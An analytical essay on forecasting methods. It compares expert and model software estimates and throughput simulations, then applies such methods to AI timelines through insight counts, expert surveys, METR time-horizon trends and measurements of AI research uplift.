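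This is still surprising, because in most fields simple formulas predict at least as well as experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl looked at about 90 comparisons of the two, from football games to liver disease, and found barely half a dozen that even weakly favoured the expert.

One condition that helped the models was calibration to the company using them. Among models with standard settings, four studies found the model worse than the average expert and one found it better. Among models derived from the company's own projects or very similar ones, two studies found the model worse and four found it better. In between were models with standard settings except for the company's own productivity figures, which did worse than the experts in one study and better in two. (The remaining results were mixed, or the studies didn't report enough detail.)

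The experts did better when they had information that wasn't in the model's inputs, such as which developers would do the work. Their average error was 36% in studies where they had such information and 157% in studies where they had only the model's inputs. The difference is probably exaggerated by one of the four studies in the second group, in which Vicinanza and colleagues gave five professionals only tables of project data. One of the five, whose background was in military software, missed by 1,107% on average. If Jørgensen weighted the four studies equally, leaving out this study would lower the 157% to about 110%. Extra information can't fully explain the experts' advantage over the model, because they were more accurate in three of the four studies where both used the same inputs.

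Vicinanza's study also shows that accuracy depends heavily on which expert or model a company picks. The best of the five professionals missed by 32%, far less than either model, and COCOMO missed by 758%. A company can choose experts a little better by looking at their past accuracy. In a study of twenty experienced developers, comparing two people's earlier errors identified the more overoptimistic one 68% of the time.

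Jørgensen and Boehm took opposite sides on this in a published debate, although both favour combining the two approaches. Jørgensen argued that the relation between size and effort is unstable, since it differed widely across twelve datasets and can change within one company as people learn or tools improve. He also argued that a formula cannot account for news such as a falling-out between the project leader and the best programmer. Boehm replied that ten studies out of sixteen are not conclusive, and that estimates made for research may be better than those made at the start of a real project, when little is settled.

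Boehm's best argument for models was that they make pressure on an estimate easier to see. A manager who wants a lower number can pressure an expert, but to get one from a model, the manager has to change the project's stated size or its ratings, and everyone can see the change. Jørgensen answered that people choose those inputs by judgment, so a manager can pressure them over the inputs instead. I think Boehm is right that a visible change is easier to challenge, but this protects only against someone who changes the inputs after seeing the result. Someone who knows the desired answer from the start can choose inputs that produce it the first time.

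Boehm once believed that companies could become almost perfect estimators by repeatedly comparing estimates with outcomes and recalibrating their models. By the end he had given up that belief because software changes too fast for the old data to stay relevant, a concession that matters more for AI.

### Counting finished items

Teams that work in short cycles often forecast without any formula for effort. They keep a list of small items, such as "let customers reset a password", and record how many they finish. Many teams give each item story points, which express its effort relative to other items. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016) defines a team's velocity as the points it completes in one cycle, so finishing four three-point items in a cycle gives a velocity of twelve. Throughput is the exact count of items finished per unit of time, as *bye bye velocity hello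 throughput* explains, so it doesn't depend on points.

Suppose a team finished 2, 5, 3, 0, 4 and 4 items in the last six weeks and has 12 left. The average is three a week, so simple division gives four weeks. A simulation also shows how likely the team is to be late, and with six weeks of history anyone can run it with a die. Each roll picks one of the past weeks and adds that week's number of items to a running total, until the total reaches 12.

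| Run | Die rolls | Items finished each week | Weeks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 6, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 4, 5, 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6, 1, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 4, 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 5, 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 4, 1, 5, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 2, 4, 5 | 6 |

Teams use a computer to repeat this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. With these numbers, the work is done within three weeks in 21% of runs, four weeks in 58%, five in 83% and six in 94%. A manager who wants to be at least 80% sure should promise five weeks. Because nobody has to state a range, this method avoids the overconfidence that made the software estimators' ranges too narrow.

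The simulation varies the pace but keeps the number of items fixed. If three more items turn up, the chance of finishing within five weeks drops from 83% to 57%. If one new item arrives each week, the list shrinks by only two a week and the expected wait is about six weeks. A team at Hitachi Energy had this problem when it compared a month of its forecasts with what happened. Lorenzo and Benji, in *Monte Carlo Simulations, Accuracy, and Unplanned Work*, describe changing the method to allow for many unplanned bugs.

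Some teams also forecast the number of items on the list. SEP's *software forecasting my process* describes breaking a sample of the large features into small items, then using that sample to simulate the total number of items for all the features. This works because the team already knows what the large features are and only has to find out how big they are.

### The evidence for item counts

If counting items predicts as well as adding up story points, a team can skip estimating. Vasco Duarte, who argues for skipping it, compared the two methods on one project in *a better way to predict project release* (2012). Forecasts from the first few cycles overestimated the project's output by 20% when he used story points and underestimated it by 4% when he counted items. With five cycles of data, the errors were 13% for story points and 4% for item counts.

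One project isn't enough to settle the question, and Duarte's wider data suggest a smaller difference. Kelly points out in *Story points 2 of 4* that the two measures are closely correlated and about equally stable in those data, and concludes that a team whose items are mostly close to an average size might as well count them. If some items are ten times as big as others, a count can mislead, because a team that does the small ones first will appear to be going faster than it is.

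The book chapter *Throughput* collects similar reports. People at the consultancy ThoughtWorks found counts and points equally predictive, and so did Nader Talai with one team. Across 25 teams, Ian Carroll found little correlation between an item's points and its delivery time. These are mostly practitioners' accounts of their own teams, often written by people who already preferred counting. Researchers have tested throughput simulations on a handful of projects, but there is nothing comparable to the sixteen studies of experts and models. The accounts suggest that counting takes less work and is probably no less accurate, but they are too weak to show that it is more accurate.

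### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research group, applied the same idea to AI in 2018. It treated AI as requiring a list of insights. The group counted the insights researchers had already made, guessed what share of the full list they represented, and divided the number remaining by the rate of discovery.

If researchers have made n insights and these are a share p of all those needed, the full list has n/p entries. That leaves n/p − n, or n(1 − p)/p, still to find. At r insights a year, the wait is

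years left = n(1 − p)/(pr)

With 100 known insights and two new ones a year, the wait is 450 years if p is 0.1, 50 years if p is 0.5, and 5.6 years if p is 0.9.

The list of past insights has little effect on the model's forecast. If stricter criteria remove half the entries, n and r both halve, and the predicted wait doesn't change. The list affects the forecast only through n/r, the number of years the known insights would have taken at the current rate. If the rate has always been constant, n/r is the age of the field. The forecast then depends almost entirely on p, which nobody can look up.

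According to Epoch AI, the Median Group listed discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a 1990s design for neural networks that process sequences, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. Users of the model can enter their own probabilities for p or choose a Pareto distribution, which gives a lot of weight to very long lists. Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

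A simple calculation shows what such a late median requires. Suppose the known insights represent 50 years of work, and the chance that the full list is more than x times as long as the known one is x^(−0.17). Counting from 2018, these assumptions closely reproduce all of those figures. They also imply a 46% chance that researchers had found less than 1% of the insights they needed. The Median Group may have used different settings, but if that implication is absurd, the dates deserve little weight. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this one 3% and the one based on computing power 50%.

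A bottom-up forecaster has the same difficulty. LeCun's list of missing abilities could be incomplete, as the software teams' lists often were. A forecaster who guesses a share instead of writing a list doesn't have to name each missing insight, but still has to know how many there are. SEP's sampling method can't help, because nobody can sample discoveries that haven't been made.

### The share of the way travelled

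The economist Robin Hanson estimated the share directly, without the list. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human abilities in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. He then asked other experts how far their own subfields had come. If a field covers a share f of the distance in 20 years, the rest takes 20(1 − f)/f years at the same pace, which is the insights formula with 20 years in place of n/r. The remaining time is 380 years if the share is 5% and 180 years if it is 10%.

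The answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) range from under 0.5% for producing explanations that people can understand to 20% for natural language processing. Two researchers said that constraint satisfaction, a kind of puzzle-solving, had already passed human level. According to the page's summary, only one expert saw acceleration, but its table, which AI Impacts later extended, shows four.

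AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned these answers into a median wait of 372 years from 2020. It assumed that progress would continue at its past average and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield got there. The same calculation on a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave 36 years, with a striking pattern:

| Respondents in the 2016 survey | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
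| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap between the two surveys. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent. If so, someone who joined the field in 2010 would have seen nearly all of it in six years, while someone who joined in 1990 would average it over twenty-six. The veterans' answers would then be a fair description of the past but a poor guide to the future, unless the recent burst was temporary.

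In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was speeding up. Acceleration can greatly shorten a forecast. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years while its pace doubles every ten. If the doubling continues, the remaining 95% takes 39 years, compared with 380 at the average pace so far. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* adds that people may not call this acceleration, because they think of steady exponential growth as normal.

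One of the answers Hanson collected can already be compared with events. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in the previous twenty years, a pace that implied reaching it in about 2093. By March 2026, according to the measurement that Cotra reported, a language model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Language models still make mistakes that people wouldn't, so whether they have reached human level is debatable, but 2093 looks much too late. Cardie's answer may have described the previous twenty years reasonably well, and the error was in assuming that the pace would continue.

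### Whether the rate of discovery is stable

If AI now helps make discoveries, a rate measured over past decades will be too low. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, looked in public records for changes of pace since the start of the year. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in finding security flaws. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by 24 June. Resampling the weeks of 2025 would have given a forecast of four or five by that date. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, went from six to 39 by early August. But the number of flaws can grow faster than their importance. In another database, all reported flaws rose by 45% in half a year, while those known to have been exploited rose by only 10%, although attackers often exploit flaws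 some time after they are reported.

Some lists of open problems in mathematics have a known length, which the insights model lacks. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about a hundred, of which people solved 13 between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the other 88 would take 47 years. Three more results came between December 2025 and August 2026, two of them with AI, although one settled only half of its problem. At that pace, counting all three as solved, the rest would take about 19 years. Three results are very few to base a rate on, and METR calls the evidence from such lists weak. The unsolved problems may also be the hardest, which would make both forecasts too early.

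METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which are probably the closest of the three to the insights that AI development needs. Software improvements to the chess program Stockfish have added about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five of the improvements, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain. Progress can also slow. The exponent in the best proven bound on the time computers need to multiply large matrices fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but has fallen by only 0.002 since 2010.

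An insights forecast therefore depends a lot on which record the rate comes from. With 100 known insights and a p of 0.5, the old rate gives a wait of 50 years. If AI insights sped up as much as cURL's disclosures, which were running at about eight times their 2025 pace, the wait would be about six years. METR suggests several reasons why the records differ, including how much money people spend on using AI for each kind of problem, so a record that is flat today could start rising if someone spends more on that kind of problem.

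General forecasting research supports using judgment under these conditions. Jørgensen cites a study in which statistical models did better than people in stable periods but worse in unstable ones. A forecaster could start from the measured rate and adjust it for what AI can now do, but the adjustment would rely on the intuition that counting was meant to replace.

AI companies may also be finding better training methods faster without publishing them, which METR considers quite plausible. The flat public records for algorithms would then understate the current rate, and outsiders would have to guess that rate as well as p.

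## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

Extrapolating a trend requires knowing what level of ability would mark the milestone, but not how much work is left. The best-known data series for this is METR's record of time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI systems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks, skilled contractors first do the work as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer:

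chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter than h, and is a quarter of h if b is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster, so it doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

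The contractors start each project with no background in it, so METR's times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the code. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait for a milestone is

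time left = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a convenient starting point. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used then. The slower pace in the table, a doubling every seven months, is METR's original estimate for 2019–2025. The faster pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, was reported by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 and amounts to tenfold growth a year. The required horizons are one month and ten years, the lower end and the middle of the range that Lifland allowed in 2025 for the superhuman coder. At 2,000 working hours a year, these are 167 and 20,000 hours.

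| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 3.8 | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| Ten years | 10.7 | May 2029 | May 2032 |

Raising the requirement from a month to ten years delays the milestone by 25 months at the fast pace and by four years at the slow one. Changing the pace from fast to slow delays it by 13 months if the requirement is a month and by three years if it is ten years. The requirement therefore matters at least as much as the pace, but forecasters know much less about it. METR can improve its estimate of the pace by testing more models, but nobody has yet seen an AI replace a company's engineers and measured its time horizon.

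The starting point is uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the fast pace. A forecaster who wants 80% reliability instead of 50% also has to start from a shorter horizon. If that horizon is a quarter as long, the wait grows by two doubling times.

Kokotajlo's threshold shows how much the forecast depends on judgment. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, which saves about six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was then using. Opus 4.6 demonstrated what AI could do without establishing how long a horizon the job requires.

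Cotra gives a reason why the threshold might be low. Several people can usefully share a month-long project, though not an hour of debugging, and a project that takes years is nearly always a collection of smaller ones. If so, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Software planners have the same trouble when integrating the parts of a project.

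Forecasters also disagree about whether the line should be straight. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Steady doubling would never make it infinite, so the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the ten-year horizon arrives after 24 months, instead of 39 with steady doubling, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36. The one-month horizon arrives only slightly sooner, after 12 months instead of 14. A curve too slight to notice in a few years of data can therefore change the forecast more than a large disagreement about the threshold does.

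### Estimates of human effort inside the trend

Trend extrapolation still depends on estimates of software effort, because METR uses them to calculate time horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Testing AI systems soon required harder tasks, and timing people on those is slow and expensive. The suite in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, has 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

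If the estimators were wrong by the same factor on every task, the forecast would change little. Doubling every task's length would double every horizon, which would leave the slope unchanged and move the forecast by one doubling time. An error confined to the long tasks matters more, because it affects only the newest models and so changes the slope. Jones found that people tend to overestimate long software tasks. If METR's estimators did the same, Opus 4.6's true horizon might be six hours instead of 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a horizon of one hour, so the doubling time would be 4.6 months instead of 3.3, and the wait for a ten-year horizon would grow from 36 months to 54. If the estimators instead overlooked half the work, as people who plan whole projects often overlook some of it, Opus 4.6's true horizon would be 24 hours and the wait would shrink to about 25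 months.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Over the 10.7 doublings to a ten-year horizon, the difference adds up to a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

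The time a task takes humans may not be a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

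This could make past progress look faster than it was, because the best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. But it doesn't explain the recent speed. The horizon doubled about every five and a half months between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and faster than that in the following year, when the tasks were getting harder again.

### Test scores, computing power and revenue

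Forecasters who don't want to depend on one set of tasks can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining results from many benchmarks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Models are less likely to max out the index than a single test, but a point on it has no meaning outside the index, whereas an hour of work at least resembles something an employer pays for. Nobody knows what score an automated coder would get. The two models at the top of the index were among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard when Hong tested them.

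The oldest trend forecasts compare computing power with the human brain. On this basis, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this record surprisingly good. That seems generous, since 2010 passed without AGI and the other predictions can't be judged yet, but the late 2020s do look far more plausible now than they did in 2000.

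Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computing it would take to *train* a human brain, counting better algorithms as if they were extra computing. This combined measure is known as effective compute. The report's median forecast was 2050, which falls to around 2030 with updated inputs. The forecast from a related model by Tom Davidson also moved earlier, from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than expected.

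The size of these revisions follows from simple arithmetic. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, the wait is 12.6 years if the supply triples each year and six years if it grows tenfold each year. A forecaster who is right about the requirement can still be years off by getting the growth rate wrong. The revisions corrected the growth rates, so they can't show whether the brain was a good guide to the requirement.

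Revenue is easier to measure than any AI capability. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. Very few people would take that date literally, because every earlier technology industry has levelled off long before reaching that size.

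The AI Futures Model makes more modest use of revenue. Its makers guess how much the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder, then estimate the level of AI ability that corresponds to that revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. They make similar calculations from time horizons and coding uplift. Each trend is used to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and a simulation estimates when a company will have that much. The simulation accounts for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI speeding up the research.

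Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, mainly because its threshold is clearer. Forecasters may disagree over whether an automated coder means an uplift of 20x or 32x, but that range is much narrower than the one for the required horizon, which runs from a month to 1,200 years. However, uplift is much harder to measure than a horizon, and many of the available figures come from developers' own reports.

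### What developers say about uplift

METR's 2025 randomised trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. This means they thought their uplift was about 1.25x when it was 0.84x, and the AI Futures Project's formula gives no date for an uplift of 0.84x.

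The tools have improved a great deal since then. The uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x comes from METR's February 2026 follow-up and is probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Participants did not have to judge their own speed. But the result compares two models on a single task, so it can help measure how fast uplift is growing, but not how large it is.

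The highest figures come from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3x to 3x. The public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

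Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, worked backwards from this figure to the speed of Anthropic's researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty.
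2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. This raises the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12x, and Cotra notes that the two numbers match well. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If algorithms and computing power had each contributed half of past progress, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x would imply a labour uplift of 2.6x to 25x, even before the third step.

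Overstated reports of uplift distort forecasts less as uplift rises. The developers in the 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff do the same, their reported 12x uplift is really 8x. Treating these as coding uplifts, with a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months, the wait is about four months from 12x and seven months from 8x. That three-month difference is small compared with the 33 months the same formula gives from the 1.2x in METR's follow-up trial. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether uplift at the leading companies is close to 10x or close to 1x.

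### How the trend forecasts have done

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good test because it relied openly on the trend. At the time, the best model could do five-hour tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster.

The result depended on the year from which the trend was measured. On the suite METR was using at the time, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. Extrapolating these rates over the 13 months from that model's release to the end of 2026 gives time horizons of 20, 26 and 62 hours, respectively. The 62-hour figure is well above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours. Two weeks after the forecast, METR's new suite reduced the doubling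 time since 2024 to 89 days, which gives 109 hours.

By March, Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. At the pace METR reported in November, the horizon would have passed 24 hours by June. Cotra also doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon by December.

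*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, started instead from the recent trend. It reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure is still about tenfold a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027, but including it in a forecast for 2026 would have made that forecast too pessimistic.

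The AI Futures Project was surprised in the same direction. In April 2026 its forecasters cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In November, Lifland and colleagues worked out that METR's findings about Anthropic meant AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of them, had given this less than a 4% chance. They responded with several new forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher:

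| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Their existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

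The last row deserves the least trust. A model that gave the present such a low probability is probably wrong somewhere, and the few runs that match the present may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the forecast moved later.

The other rows agree fairly well, but they aren't independent evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of it, so if AI is helping Anthropic less than METR thinks, several of these dates are too early.

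All these misses were on the slow side, and all were in forecasts of benchmark results and related indexes, or of the pace of progress inferred from them. They might be a reason to trust the steepest recent trend when forecasting such measures, but they don't show whether longer horizons on METR's tasks mean that AI can do equally long pieces of real work.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

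*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. When Naam compared the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the most capable model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's horizon of about 9 minutes.

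The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running finished models). These results fit Naam's figure reasonably well, because a METR-type curve through 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours crosses 50% at a little over two hours.

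OpenAI had sounded more confident in an earlier post in the same series. In that post, from September, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two posts may be consistent, because OpenAI didn't say there how often the intern succeeds at the longest tasks, and "well-defined" excludes much of what researchers do. Cotra made a similar distinction in March, when agents already seemed able to do more than a hundred hours of work on extremely well-specified programs, such as a compiler, but only about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

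Naam responds to three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. The first objection has some force because Naam converted ECI scores into hours to get the long horizons instead of measuring them directly, so an error in the conversion would change all the ratios. If the second is true, Naam's figures and METR's assessment could both be right, since they describe different companies. This objection is hard to test because, as Naam complains, Anthropic has not released comparable data.

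Impossible tasks could greatly shorten an AI's measured time horizon. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, perhaps because of a missing file or a flawed idea, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On METR's curve with b = 1, that cuts the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of its true length. If 19% are impossible, it falls to a twentieth, and at 20% it falls to zero. METR checks its tasks and repairs or removes broken ones, but nobody does that for everyday work. A ratio of 33 at 80% success could therefore come mostly from a moderate number of impossible tasks.

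The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, falling by less than 40% when 19% of tasks are impossible. If the horizon on METR's tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months after February, it had reached about 56 hours by October, about 26 times the roughly two hours that OpenAI's figures imply. Part of that gap arises because METR measures task length by a newcomer's time and OpenAI by the time of an employee who knows the project. If the newcomer takes three times as long, a two-hour task at OpenAI would count as six hours at METR. After correcting for both impossible tasks and this difference in timing, METR's horizon would still be about five times as long, most likely because the work at OpenAI is messier.

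METR's own November update supports this. It added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on those where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

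For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If real work always lags METR's tasks by a factor of 33, the trend still holds and every date becomes five doublings later, which is 18 months at the fast pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizon. If that continues, the dates in the table above are too early by much more than 18 months. But the comparison covers only four months at one company, and when the horizon is measured at 80% success, a small rise in the share of impossible tasks could hide a large improvement in the AI.

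## Whether AI progress resembles a software project

Software projects often run late because of work that nobody listed. In April 2025 Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the forecast behind *AI 2027* could have left out work in the same way. One of the forecasters partly agreed.

### Newman's objection and the replies

Newman based this objection on Hofstadter's law, the half-joking rule that a job takes longer than expected even when the planner has allowed for the rule. Building superintelligence would be an extremely complex project, and the forecast had reduced it to five milestones. Newman also pointed out that the estimates depended on a long series of guesses, so the final date deserved much less confidence than any single step.

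Kokotajlo replied that the critique was reasonable and that Hofstadter's law was basically the planning fallacy. If the forecasters had in effect been planning, they probably had a bias to correct, but Kokotajlo wasn't sure how far their method resembled planning and wanted to think about it more.

The answer differs between parts of the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the gap for vague goals much as a project manager estimates a task, so a correction for ordinary setbacks makes sense there. For the time-horizon gap, they started from a doubling time METR had measured over several years. Any setbacks AI companies had in those years already slowed that trend, so adding time for ordinary setbacks would count them twice.

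Another counterargument, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that if research always takes longer than expected, the delay affects humans and AIs equally. *AI 2027* expresses AI's help as a speedup over what human researchers would achieve by default, so the delay cancels out. Greenblatt conceded that Hofstadter's law applies to the estimates of how long humans alone would need, but thought those were already quite long. Newman replied that the law would apply to the speedup too. For example, a company might own an AI that could do all of its research and still take time to adopt it everywhere.

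### What cancels and what does not

Greenblatt's argument defends the speedup, but the date also depends on how long the work would take humans alone. If humans alone would need 38 years instead of 19 to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, that step takes 0.6 calendar years instead of 0.3 at the same speedup.

Applying the AI speedup to a forecast is safe only if the work the forecasters forgot is as easy to accelerate as the work they listed. Suppose a step would take humans ten years, with nine spent on thinking and programming, which AI makes 25 times as fast, and one spent waiting for experiments and equipment, which AI can't shorten. With AI, the step takes 1.36 years. If the forecasters forgot another two years of work, the human-only time rises by 20%, whatever the work is. The time with AI rises by only 6% if the forgotten work is thinking and programming,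 but by 147% if it is waiting.

The size of the correction also depends on which part of the forecast it applies to. Adding a third to the year or so between the superhuman coder and superintelligence delays superintelligence by about four months. Lifland's seven gaps had a median total of about 53 months at the 2024 rate of progress, so a one-third overrun there would add about 18 months, before allowing for any help from AI. Greenblatt's argument therefore helps least with the part of the forecast where an overrun would add the most time.

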